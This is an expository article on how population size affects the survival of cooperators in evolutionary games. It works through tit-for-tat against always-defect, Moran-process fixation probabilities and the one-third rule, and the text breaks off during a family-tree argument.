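# How population size affects the survival of cooperators in evolutionary games

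## The games and the two models of evolution

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematical biology, also used in economics and the social sciences, that studies how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what others do. Its models describe a population whose members follow fixed rules, called strategies, as they play a game with one another and collect payoffs. Members with higher payoffs leave more offspring or, if the model concerns culture rather than genes, attract more imitators. John Maynard Smith and George Price launched the field in 1973 with a paper on why fighting animals seldom kill one another. Most of its applications today concern cooperation.

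Cooperation is hard for such models to explain because a cooperator lowers its own payoff to benefit another individual. In the classic theory, which assumes an infinite population, a lone cooperator's lineage dies out among defectors. Real populations are finite, so chance matters. A lone cooperator may leave more offspring than expected from its payoff, and its descendants may eventually take over the population. The probability of a takeover, and whether natural selection raises or lowers it, depend on the game and the population size.

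### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S, yet two defectors get less than two cooperators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

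Theorists often use a simpler special case, the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost C to give the other player a benefit B, with B larger than C, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators earn B − C each, two defectors earn 0, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −C and the defector gets B. This case is simpler because the cost of cooperating is the same whatever the partner does. In the general Prisoner's Dilemma, that cost can depend on the partner's choice. With the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a cooperator gives up 2 points against another cooperator and 1 point against a defector.

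When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on the last one. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Its natural opponent is always defect (AllD). *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) pits the two against each other over ten rounds with the values just given, and its numbers are a convenient running example.

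Two TFT players cooperate throughout and earn 10 × 3 = 30 each. Two AllD players earn 10 × 1 = 10 each. When TFT meets AllD, it loses the first round and defects in the other nine, which gives TFT 0 + 9 = 9 and AllD 5 + 9 = 14. In the usual notation, with A for the cooperative strategy and B for the other:

| Payoff to | against TFT (A) | against AllD (B) |
|---|---|---|
| TFT (A) | a = 30 | b = 9 |
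| AllD (B) | c = 14 | d = 10 |

Repetition changes the game so that each strategy is the best reply to itself. AllD still does better than TFT against AllD, 10 to 9, but it now does much worse against TFT, 14 to 30. With these payoff values, the change requires more than two rounds, because in a two-round game AllD and TFT both earn 6 points against TFT. The number of rounds need not be fixed in advance. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, for instance, the game has an uncertain end, but a game that lasts ten rounds on average yields the same table because payoffs add up from round to round.

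The example is deliberately limited to two strategies. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, counts 16 deterministic strategies that look back one round and 65,536 that look back two. TFT also does poorly if players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Two TFT players then fall into long runs of retaliation, and in a long game their average payoff drops from 3 points a round towards 2.25, the mean of the four payoffs. The pair is still worth studying because it isolates the difficulty of getting started, since TFT does slightly badly while it is rare but very well once it is common.

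### The infinite population

The replicator equation is the standard description of how strategies spread in an infinite population. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) write in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* that it is still the field's most widely used equation, half a century after its beginnings.

Let x be the share of A in the population. Everybody meets everybody else at random, so a player's partner is an A with probability x and a B with probability 1 − x. The average payoffs are then

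π_A = ax + b(1 − x) and π_B = cx + d(1 − x).

The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts with separate generations. The share of a strategy in the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population. If the change from one generation to the next is small, a differential equation approximates it. In its most common form, which differs from the encyclopedia's only in how fast time runs, the equation for two strategies is

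dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d].

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when only one strategy is present, so a strategy that is absent stays absent. Everywhere else the square bracket decides the direction. It is a straight line in x, running from b − d when A is vanishingly rare to a − c when A is nearly universal, and a straight line crosses zero at most once. That leaves three generic outcomes, as Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, list them:

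| Payoffs | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a > c and b > d, or both reversed | Dominance: one strategy takes over from any mixed start | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection takes over |
| a < c and b > d | Coexistence: each strategy does better when rare, and the population settles at a mixture | Hawk–Dove, a contest in which injury costs more than the prize is worth |
| a > c and b < d | Two stable states: whichever strategy starts on the right side of a threshold takes over | TFT against AllD |

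In the donation game the bracket reduces to −C, so the cooperators' share of the population falls whatever its size, even at 99 per cent.

With two stable states the threshold is the share at which both strategies earn the same. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for x gives

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

This is the invasion barrier, which in the example equals (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. When TFT makes up 5 per cent of the population, it earns 10.05 on average and AllD earns 10.2, so TFT declines. At 10 per cent, TFT earns 11.1 and AllD 10.4, so TFT grows.

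A single TFT player cannot pass the barrier of 1/17, because one individual in an infinite population has a share smaller than any positive number. Practically all its partners are AllD, so it earns 9 while the residents earn 10, and under the equation its share falls towards zero. Playing more rounds lowers the barrier but does not remove it. With the same single-round payoffs, the barrier for m rounds is 1/(2m − 3), so it is 1/197 for a hundred rounds. TFT can spread under the equation only if enough TFT players arrive together. With a barrier of 1/17 and a population of a million, that means almost 59,000 players.

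The equation assumes that the game is the only source of differences in reproduction. Tarnita and Traulsen show that it can predict the wrong winner if the two types would grow at different rates even without the game and limits on growth keep their numbers bounded. Cooperators that would grow fast enough without the game can survive alongside defectors in what looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma. The finite model below, in its usual form, makes the same assumption, so comparing the two models still isolates the effect of population size. But both models may give wrong predictions for real microbes or animals, whose growth rates can differ for reasons other than the game.

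### The finite population

The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran devised for genetics, models discrete individuals in a population of constant size N, where i individuals play A. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) treats the Moran process as the canonical model for finite populations and the replicator equation as the canonical model for infinite ones.

Each step begins with payoffs. Every individual plays every other individual but never itself, so an A player has i − 1 partners of its own type and N − i of the other. Its average payoff is [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1), and that of a B player is [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1). Payoff then becomes fitness by the rule

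fitness = 1 − w + w × average payoff,

where w, the selection intensity, runs from 0 to 1. At w = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and the game makes no difference; at w = 1 fitness is simply the payoff. In the replicator equation w would change only the speed, because it multiplies the payoff difference and leaves the sign alone. In a finite population it changes the odds, since it sets how strongly selection pulls against chance.

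Next, one individual reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Its single offspring inherits its strategy and replaces an individual chosen uniformly at random, possibly the parent. The number of A players therefore rises by one, falls by one or stays the same.

In a population of one TFT player and nine AllD players, with w = 1, the TFT player meets only AllD players and earns 9. Each AllD player meets one TFT and eight AllD players and earns (14 + 80)/9, about 10.4. The TFT player reproduces with probability 9/(9 + 94), or 8.7 per cent, and its offspring replaces an AllD player nine times out of ten. The number of TFT players therefore rises to two with probability 7.9 per cent, falls to zero with probability 9.1 per cent, and stays at one with probability 83 per cent.

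A lone TFT player in a population of ten scores less than the AllD players because it cannot play itself and so has nobody to cooperate with. By the infinite-population formula, TFT should be ahead, since one in ten is a larger share than the barrier of 1/17. With two TFT players, TFT does lead, with about 11.3 points to 10.9 for AllD.

Without mutations, every run eventually reaches a state in which everyone plays A or everyone plays B, and the population can never change after that. This happens even in games where the replicator equation predicts lasting coexistence, although Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that the average time to reach such a state then grows exponentially with N.

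N is the number of individuals that compete to reproduce or to be imitated, and it is easily confused with two other numbers. The first is the game group size, n, which is the number of players in a single round. It is two in every game described so far, however large the population. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* has a population of N individuals play either the donation game or its many-player version, the public goods game, in which the members of a group pay into a common pot and share what comes out. Changing n in that game does not change N. The second is the founder number, which is the number of individuals that start a new, separately growing group. If an experimenter puts three bacteria into each of a hundred tubes and lets them multiply, the founder number is three, but the population in each tube may soon reach millions.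 A result about small N does not by itself imply anything about small n or few founders.

### Drift, and what counts as selection

Suppose the ten individuals all have the same fitness, and one is marked A. While A has only one member, it still has a 9 per cent chance in each step of gaining another and a 9 per cent chance of losing the one it has. Its numbers rise and fall by chance until A has either vanished or filled the population. Biologists call this random drift. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) points out that these fluctuations shrink as the population grows. The replicator equation leaves them out.

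Drift provides the baseline for measuring the effect of selection. In a population without fitness differences, the descendants of one current member will eventually make up the whole population. All N members are equally likely to be that ancestor, so each has a chance of 1/N, which is 10 per cent among ten individuals and 0.1 per cent among a thousand. The chance that the descendants of a single mutant take over is its fixation probability, ρ, which one can calculate exactly from the payoffs, w and N. Selection favours the mutant strategy replacing the resident one if ρ is above 1/N and opposes the replacement if ρ is below 1/N, though it can still happen by chance.

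Taylor and colleagues say that selection favours A invading B if a lone A player has a higher fitness than the B players around it. This condition covers only the start of the process. Whether selection favours A replacing B depends on the fixation probability, which takes into account every step from one A player to N, so the two tests can disagree. For the payoffs a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, a lone A is less fit than the B players, yet its chance of taking over exceeds 1/N in populations of 10 to 76. For a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1, a lone A in a population of 20 is fitter than the B players, but its chance of taking over is below 1/20.

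The second game also shows why a fixation probability above 1/N does not make A the more successful strategy overall. At population sizes from 30 to 649, a lone A in a population of B and a lone B in a population of A are both more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. When mutations are rare, which strategy prevails in the long run depends on how the two fixation probabilities compare.

Selection opposes TFT invading AllD at every population size, because a lone TFT player earns 9 while the AllD players around it earn 10 + 4/(N − 1). Nowak and colleagues nevertheless found that selection favours TFT replacing AllD over a range of intermediate population sizes.

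## The chance that one cooperator takes over

The fixation probability in a Moran process with two strategies has an exact formula. It follows from just the chances of gaining or losing one A player in a single step.

### From single steps to a takeover

Suppose that i of the N individuals play A, and write f_i for the fitness of an A player and g_i for that of a B player. The number of A players rises by one if an A reproduces and its offspring replaces a B. The probability of this is

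U_i = [i f_i / (i f_i + (N − i) g_i)] × (N − i)/N.

The number falls by one if a B reproduces and its offspring replaces an A, with probability

D_i = [(N − i) g_i / (i f_i + (N − i) g_i)] × i/N.

The ratio D_i/U_i equals g_i/f_i. The numbers of A and B individuals cancel because a rise and a fall each need one A and one B, one to reproduce and the other to die. A fall is therefore more likely than a rise only if B is the fitter strategy, no matter how rare A is.

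Now let φ_i be the chance that A eventually takes over when it starts with i players. With no A players the chance is φ_0 = 0, with N of them it is φ_N = 1, and the fixation probability ρ is φ_1. In between, one step leads to i + 1, to i − 1 or back to i, so

φ_i = U_i φ_{i+1} + D_i φ_{i−1} + (1 − U_i − D_i) φ_i.

Rearranging gives U_i(φ_{i+1} − φ_i) = D_i(φ_i − φ_{i−1}). Steps in which nothing changes drop out because they delay the outcome without affecting it.

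The differences in this equation have a meaning of their own, and Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*, build their analysis on them. The difference y_i = φ_i − φ_{i−1} is the amount that the i-th A player adds to the chance of a takeover. The equation above then becomes

y_{i+1} = (g_i/f_i) y_i.

The first A player adds ρ, the second adds ρ × g_1/f_1, the third adds ρ × (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2), and so on. Together the N contributions must come to 1, because they bridge the whole distance from φ_0 to φ_N. Solving for ρ gives

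ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} Π_{i=1}^{k} g_i/f_i).

Each product in the sum is the amount that the (k + 1)th A player adds to the chance of takeover, divided by the amount the first one adds. If we ignore steps in which the number of A players stays the same, the product up to k also equals the chance of an unbroken fall from k A players to none, divided by the chance of an unbroken rise from one to k + 1. A large product therefore means that the fall is much more likely than the rise.

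If cooperators and defectors always have equal fitness, every product is 1 and ρ is 1/N. Otherwise, ρ exceeds 1/N exactly when the N − 1 products average less than 1. The ratio g_1/f_1 appears in every product, while g_{N−1}/f_{N−1} appears only in the last, so a disadvantage when cooperators are rare affects ρ more than an equal advantage when they are common.

For a mutant whose fitness is always r times that of the residents, the products are powers of 1/r and the formula simplifies to ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In a population of 100, a steady 1 per cent advantage raises the chance of a takeover from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, so even a useful mutation usually disappears.

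The derivation works because the population's state is a single number, the count of A players, which changes by one at a time. Traulsen and Hauert point out that no exact formula exists for the Wright–Fisher process, a model that replaces the whole population in each generation. Adding a third type also causes difficulty, because describing the population then takes two numbers. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, note that general formulas for three or more types have been lacking even when selection is weak, and they provide approximations for that case.

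### Tit-for-tat in populations of two, three and four

In the running example, the payoffs are a = 30, b = 9, c = 14 and d = 10, and the selection intensity is w = 0.1, so fitness is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the average payoff.

In a population of two, the TFT player meets AllD and earns 9, for a fitness of 1.8. The AllD player meets TFT and earns 14, for a fitness of 2.3. The formula for ρ, the chance that TFT takes over, then has only one product, 2.3/1.8 = 1.278, so ρ = 1/(1 + 1.278) = 0.439.

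In a population of three, a lone TFT player again has fitness 1.8. Each AllD player meets one TFT and one AllD player, averages 12 and has fitness 2.1, so the ratio of AllD to TFT fitness is 2.1/1.8 = 1.167. With two TFT players, each averages 19.5 and has fitness 2.85, while the remaining AllD player averages 14 and has fitness 2.3, so the ratio is 2.3/2.85 = 0.807. The product of the two ratios is 0.942, and the chance that the lone TFT player takes over is ρ = 1/(1 + 1.167 + 0.942) = 0.322.

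A population of four passes through three mixed states:

| TFT players (i) | TFT fitness f_i | AllD fitness g_i | g_i/f_i | Product up to i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 1.130 | 1.130 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.17 | 0.867 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 2.30 | 0.719 | 0.704 |

Adding 1 to the three products gives 3.81, so ρ = 0.262. Side by side, the results are:

| N | Fixation probability ρ | Neutral benchmark 1/N | Relative fixation rate Nρ |
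|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.500 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.322 | 0.333 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.250 | 1.05 |

TFT's chance of taking over falls from 44 to 26 per cent as the population grows from two to four, because there are more individuals to replace. A neutral mutant's chance falls faster, from 50 to 25 per cent. TFT is most likely to take over in the population of two, but selection opposes it most strongly there, so a takeover is due to luck. Selection makes a takeover more likely than luck alone would only in the population of four.

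The table for N = 4 shows that selection can favour the takeover of a strategy that it opposes when the strategy is rare. With one TFT player, AllD is fitter, and the number of TFT players is 13 per cent more likely to fall than to rise. With two or more, a rise is more likely than a fall, and with three, a fall is 28 per cent less likely than a rise. The products of these fall-to-rise ratios average 0.94. Because this is below 1, TFT's later advantage outweighs its initial disadvantage, even though the first ratio is a factor in every product. TFT's overall chance of taking over equals that of a mutant with a constant fitness advantage of about 3.3 per cent. In the population of three, the same calculation gives a constant disadvantage of about 3.4 per cent.

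As N grows from two to four, a single TFT player faces a smaller disadvantage. The ratio of AllD's fitness to TFT's falls from 1.278 to 1.167 and then 1.130, because the AllD players spend more of their games on one another and fewer on exploiting the newcomer. The range of TFT numbers at which selection favours TFT also grows, from none in a population of two. In very large populations, however, Nρ drops below 1 again.

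The raw chance, ρ, does not fall with N in every game. *More can be better* (2022), which covers the possible orderings of the four payoffs, finds that in many games where each strategy does better when rare, ρ drops sharply to a minimum in a small population and then rises as N increases further. This pattern appears in none of the six orderings with two stable states, the class that includes TFT against AllD.

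### The approximation for weak selection

The exact formula is easy to evaluate but hard to interpret. Taylor and colleagues remark that one cannot solve the condition ρ > 1/N explicitly for N. Theorists therefore often assume weak selection, where w is close to 0 and the formula simplifies.

Let Δ_i be the average payoff of an A player minus that of a B player when there are i A players. For small w, the ratio g_i/f_i is approximately 1 − wΔ_i. Multiplying such ratios and dropping everything of order w² turns the product up to k into 1 − w(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k). In the sum over all the products, Δ_1 then turns up N − 1 times, Δ_2 turns up N − 2 times, and Δ_{N−1} once. The result is

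1/ρ ≈ N − w Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} (N − i)Δ_i.

Since Δ_i is a straight line in i, the textbook formulas for sums of whole numbers and of squares finish the job:

Nρ ≈ 1 + (w/6)(αN − β), with α = a + 2b − c − 2d and β = 2a + b + c − 4d.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, derive the expansion in this first-order form. If selection is weak enough, it favours A replacing B when αN is larger than β and opposes the replacement when αN is smaller. In very large populations only the sign of α matters, which gives the one-third rule.

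For the ten-round game, α is 14 and β is 43, so TFT needs a population larger than 43/14, or about 3.07, and a population of three is just too small. Nowak and colleagues calculate that, under weak selection with the same single-round payoffs, TFT needs more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, so eleven would be enough, and more than 6.75 in a population of four. In a population of two, no number of rounds is enough, because the condition reduces to b > c and TFT always finishes its match with AllD five points behind.

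How good is the approximation? It puts Nρ on the correct side of 1 for all three population sizes, but its magnitudes at w = 0.1 are poor:

| N | Nρ, exact, w = 0.1 | Nρ, approximate, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.22 |

The approximation is inaccurate at w = 0.1 because that value is not small when payoffs run up to 30. A lone TFT player has a fitness of 1.8, and half of that comes from the game. The approximation assumes that fitness is close to 1, so it exaggerates the effect of a payoff difference on individuals whose fitness is 2 or 3. It is much more accurate at w = 0.01 and N = 4, where it gives 1.022 and the exact value is 1.017.

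Stronger selection can raise or lower Nρ. For N = 4, the exact Nρ is 1.017 at w = 0.01, 1.049 at w = 0.1 and 1.035 at w = 1. According to Nowak and colleagues, however, if Nρ starts to fall as w rises from zero, it stays below 1 for every w up to 1, so the weak-selection condition can also rule out an advantage under strong selection. This applies to the population of three with ten-round games, where selection does not favour a TFT takeover at any intensity.

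### When one defector replaces the cooperators

Takeovers also happen in the other direction. Write ρ_A for the fixation probability of a lone A among B players, which was simply ρ until now, and ρ_B for that of a lone B among A players. A lone B succeeds when the N − 1 A players around it fail, so ρ_B = 1 − φ_{N−1}. This is y_N, the contribution of the last A player. Going from the first contribution to the last means multiplying by all the fitness ratios, and therefore

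ρ_B/ρ_A = Π_{i=1}^{N−1} g_i/f_i.

The rows below give the contributions of successive TFT players for TFT and AllD. The first entry in each row is ρ_A and the last is ρ_B.

| N | 1st TFT player | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average (1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.561 | | | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.322 | 0.375 | 0.303 | | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.185 | 0.250 |

Two tests are currently used to judge whether A is successful. A passes the neutral test, ρ_A > 1/N, if a single A is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant would be. It passes the reverse test, ρ_A > ρ_B, if a single A is more likely to take over a population of B than a single B is to take over a population of A. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026), for example, derives a separate condition for each test.

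The two tests disagree in the population of three. TFT replaces AllD with probability 0.322, and AllD replaces TFT with probability 0.303, so TFT passes the reverse test. But it fails the neutral test, because 0.322 is less than a third. Selection opposes both takeovers, but it opposes AllD's more strongly. In the population of four, TFT passes both tests, and AllD's 0.185 chance of replacing TFT is below the neutral 0.25. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) uses "fully favours" only for this combination.

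The neutral test is about a single event: given a population of defectors and one cooperator, does selection help or hinder the takeover? The reverse test concerns the long run. Suppose that mutations are so rare that each mutant's lineage has died out or taken over before the next mutant arrives. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) requires a mutation rate far below 1/N² for this. The population then spends nearly all its time in one of the two uniform states, and McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, give the share of time it spends as all-A as

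ρ_A/(ρ_A + ρ_B).

TFT holds the population 44 per cent of the time when there are two players, 51.5 per cent when there are three and 59 per cent when there are four. Three players are therefore enough for TFT to hold the population more than half the time, even though selection works against every one of its takeovers.

The formula assumes that both kinds of mutant arise equally often. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, show that this assumption can fail if some individuals have many more neighbours than others and mutations occur as individuals copy one another. Comparing the two fixation probabilities then requires multiplying each by the rate at which its mutants appear. In the well-mixed populations considered here, where everyone plays everyone, equal rates are a reasonable default.

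Which test is harder to pass depends on the game. If A does badly while rare and well when common, as TFT does in populations of three or more, Souza and colleagues prove that the contributions first rise and then fall. The smallest contribution is therefore the first or the last, so those two cannot both be above average, and an A that passes the neutral test must also pass the reverse test. If A does well while rare and badly when common, the contributions fall and then rise, and the first and last can both be above average. This happens in the earlier game with a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1 at N = 30 and w = 1. A passes the neutral test there but fails the reverse test, because a lone A's chance of taking over is only about two-thirds of a lone B's. If one strategy is fitter in every mixture, the contributions steadily rise or steadily fall, and the two tests give the same result.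 Cooperators in the donation game, which is of this kind, fail both tests.

Weak selection shows the difference between the tests most plainly. The expansion of the ratio is

ρ_A/ρ_B ≈ 1 + w Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} Δ_i = 1 + (w/2)[N(a + b − c − d) − 2(a − d)].

The reverse test counts every payoff difference once, whereas the neutral test counts the difference at i A players N − i times. In the population of three, TFT trails by 3 points when there is one TFT player and leads by 5.5 when there are two. The reverse test therefore gives −3 + 5.5 = 2.5, while the neutral test counts the early deficit twice and gives −6 + 5.5 = −0.5. The neutral test still gives extra weight to the early stages as N grows. For a game with two stable states in a large population under weak selection, A passes the reverse test if the invasion barrier is below one half, but passes the neutral test only if the barrier is below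 one third.

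## The one-third rule

The threshold of one third comes from a theorem that Nowak and colleagues proved in 2004. If selection is weak enough, it favours A replacing B in a population of size N when

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

This is the earlier condition αN > β with A's payoffs on the left and B's on the right. In a large population the constants 1, 2 and 4 hardly matter, and dividing by N leaves

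a + 2b > c + 2d.

Suppose that each strategy is the best reply to itself, so that a > c and d > b. The condition then amounts to a − c > 2(d − b), which means that A's payoff advantage over B against an A player must be more than twice its disadvantage against a B player. The invasion barrier x* equals the disadvantage divided by the sum of the advantage and the disadvantage, so the condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3. Theorists call this the one-third rule or one-third law.

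In a finite population, a lone mutant's descendants can cross the barrier by chance. If the barrier is below one third, their advantage above it more than offsets their disadvantage below it.

In the donation game, a single cooperator still has no better chance of taking over the population than a neutral mutant, because the condition for a better chance becomes −3B − 3C(N − 1) > 0, which is false at every population size.

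### How many rounds tit-for-tat needs

With the usual single-round payoffs and m rounds, TFT and AllD have a = 3m, b = m − 1, c = m + 4 and d = m. Putting these into the theorem gives

m > (6N + 3)/(2N − 4).

This formula gives the thresholds of 10.5 rounds for a population of three and 6.75 for a population of four. As N grows, the required number of rounds falls towards three but never reaches it. Solving for N gives N > (4m + 3)/(2m − 6), or N > 43/14 for the ten-round game.

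| Rounds | Invasion barrier x* | N must exceed | Smallest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | – | none |
| 4 | 1/5 | 9.50 | 10 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 5.75 | 6 |
| 7 | 1/11 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 3.07 | 4 |
| 11 | 1/19 | 2.94 | 3 |
| 100 | 1/197 | 2.08 | 3 |

In the three-round game, TFT is already the best reply to itself, and under the replicator equation it would win from any share above one third. But because this threshold is exactly one third, the condition for weak selection to favor a takeover by a single TFT player reduces to 0 > 15, so weak selection opposes the takeover at every population size. With four rounds, weak selection favors it in populations of ten or more.

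A strategy that satisfies the one-third rule is still unlikely to take over. For the ten-round game with N = 100 and w = 0.0001, the weak-selection formula gives TFT a chance of about 1.02 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under neutral drift, so most of its chance comes from luck. The formula holds only when w is small relative to 1/N, so a selection intensity that counts as weak in a population of a hundred may be too strong in a population of a million.

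The theorem nevertheless changes what it means for defection to be stable. In the classic theory, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that a very small share of mutants cannot invade, and both TFT and AllD qualify in the ten-round game. Nowak and colleagues propose that a strategy is an ESS in a finite population if a single mutant has a lower fitness than the residents and its chance of taking over is below 1/N. Under weak selection, only AllD meets both conditions in a population of two, both strategies do in a population of three, and only TFT does in populations of four or more.

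### Why the fraction is one third

The 2004 proof shows by calculation that the threshold is one-third, but does not explain why. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) found the reason in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* by examining whom the players meet during an invasion attempt, which lasts from the arrival of one A player until its lineage either dies out or takes over.

The analysis begins with the neutral Moran process. A takeover attempt spends an average of N/j steps with exactly j A players in the population. Ohtsuki and colleagues leave out the many steps in which an individual replaces another of its own type, since these change nothing. The chance that a step does change the number of A players is 2j(N − j)/N². Multiplying the two gives an average of 2(N − j)/N changes from each state. An average attempt therefore includes almost two changes from the state with one A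 player, one from the state in which A makes up half the population, and hardly any from states close to a takeover, because most attempts die out early.

Weak selection barely alters these frequencies, but they determine how much each payoff difference matters. A population of four leaves the state with one TFT player an average of 1.5 times per attempt, the state with two 1 time and the state with three 0.5 times. With the states weighted by these numbers, a TFT player meets TFT and AllD players in the ratio 2 to 7, and an AllD player meets them in the ratio 5 to 4. In the ten-round game, TFT then averages 13.7 points and AllD 12.2. The same calculation for a population of three gives TFT 12.5 points and AllD 12.7, so three players are too few.

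For any N, the two ratios are N − 2 to 2N − 1 and N + 1 to 2N − 4. These are the coefficients in the theorem, so the theorem compares average payoffs over an invasion attempt. The ratios differ in small populations because players don't play against themselves. In large populations both ratios approach 1 to 2, so both A and B players meet B players twice as often as they meet A players.

"Twice as often" refers only to the steps that change the population. If we count every step, A makes up on average only about 13 per cent of a population of 1,000 during a neutral attempt, and this share falls towards zero as N grows. The extra steps are mostly B players replacing one another, which doesn't affect A's chances.

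The result can also be explained geometrically. A graph of the number of changes against the share of A is a triangle, tallest where A is rare and falling to zero where A is universal. The payoff difference between A and B is a straight line. Averaging this line with the triangle as weights gives the line's height at the triangle's centre of gravity, which lies a third of the way from the tall end. Selection therefore favours A replacing B in a large population if A earns more than B when it makes up one third of the population. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could use this rule by measuring fitness in a large population with one third A players. Measuring a fixation probability directly would mean repeating an evolution experiment roughly as many times as there are individuals in the population.

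In this form, the rule also covers games in which each strategy does better when rare. In these games A earns more than B when A's share is below its level in the stable mixture, so selection favours A only if that mixture contains more than one third A. Traulsen and Hauert put this threshold at two thirds, but the inequality from which they derive it gives one third. In the earlier game with a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1, the stable mixture is half A and, by the theorem, selection favours A in populations of 30 or more, which confirms the lower figure.

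### Risk dominance

In a large population under weak selection, the reverse test, ρ_A > ρ_B, requires only that the barrier be below one half, or equivalently that a + b > c + d. Economists call a strategy that meets this condition risk-dominant. It is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do and so gives each option a probability of one half. To pass the one-third rule, A must be the better choice even for a player who expects to meet another A with probability one third.

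The threshold is a half because the reverse test weights every state equally. The weights form a rectangle instead of a triangle, and the rectangle's centre of gravity is in the middle.

Combining the two thresholds and applying them to both AllD and TFT gives four cases, which Traulsen and Hauert list for games of this type. The last column gives the average lengths of a repeated game with an uncertain end for each case.

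| Invasion barrier for TFT | TFT replacing AllD | AllD replacing TFT | Likelier takeover | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | Selection opposes it | Selection favours it | By AllD | 2 to 2.25 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Selection opposes it | Selection opposes it | By AllD | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Selection opposes it | Selection opposes it | By TFT | 2.5 to 3 |
| Below 1/3 | Selection favours it | Selection opposes it | By TFT | More than 3 |

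With an average of 2.75 rounds, selection in a large population opposes both takeovers, but TFT prevails more than half of the time if mutations are rare, as in the population of three playing the ten-round game. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite a similar result from two 1993 economic models, one by Kandori and colleagues and one by Young. Players in these models usually choose the best reply to the current population but occasionally switch at random, and the population plays the risk-dominant strategy most of the time.

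Risk dominance is also a more reliable criterion than the one-third rule under stronger selection. Traulsen and Hauert show that in a large population under the Fermi process, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability at any selection intensity. In this model of imitation, a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with another's and copies the other with a probability that rises smoothly with the payoff difference.

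One half is also a threshold in coexistence games, where selection holds the population near a stable mixture until chance eventually removes one strategy. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) derives a "near one-half law" for these games. The strategy that is more common in the stable mixture almost always survives, unless its share is within a narrow band around one half. At exactly one half, the two strategies are about equally likely to survive.

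### Other ways of reproducing and imitating

The one-third rule holds for the Moran process, which replaces one individual at a time, for the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces everyone at once, and for many models in between. *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One-Third Law of Evolution* (Lessard, 2011) shows that the rule depends on the shape of the family tree. *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift* (Pfaffelhuber and Vogt, 2012) gives two proofs of the rule, both of which trace ancestors backwards in time.

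For two-player games, the family-tree argument is short enough to give here. Pick three individuals from a large population without selection: a focal player, its partner in the game, and a competitor whose offspring might take the place of the focal player's. Follow their ancestry back, and measure time in units of the average time that two lines take to merge in a common ancestor. Payoffs can tip the balance between the focal player and the competitor only while their two lines are separate, since otherwise both have the same strategy. This lasts one unit on average, and it divides into three equal parts:

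- For a third of a unit all three lines are separate, because any of three pairs can merge and the first merger comes three times as fast.
- With probability one third, the partner's line then joins the focal player's, and one more unit passes on average before the remaining two lines merge.
- With probability one third, the partner's line joins the competitor's instead, and again one unit follows.

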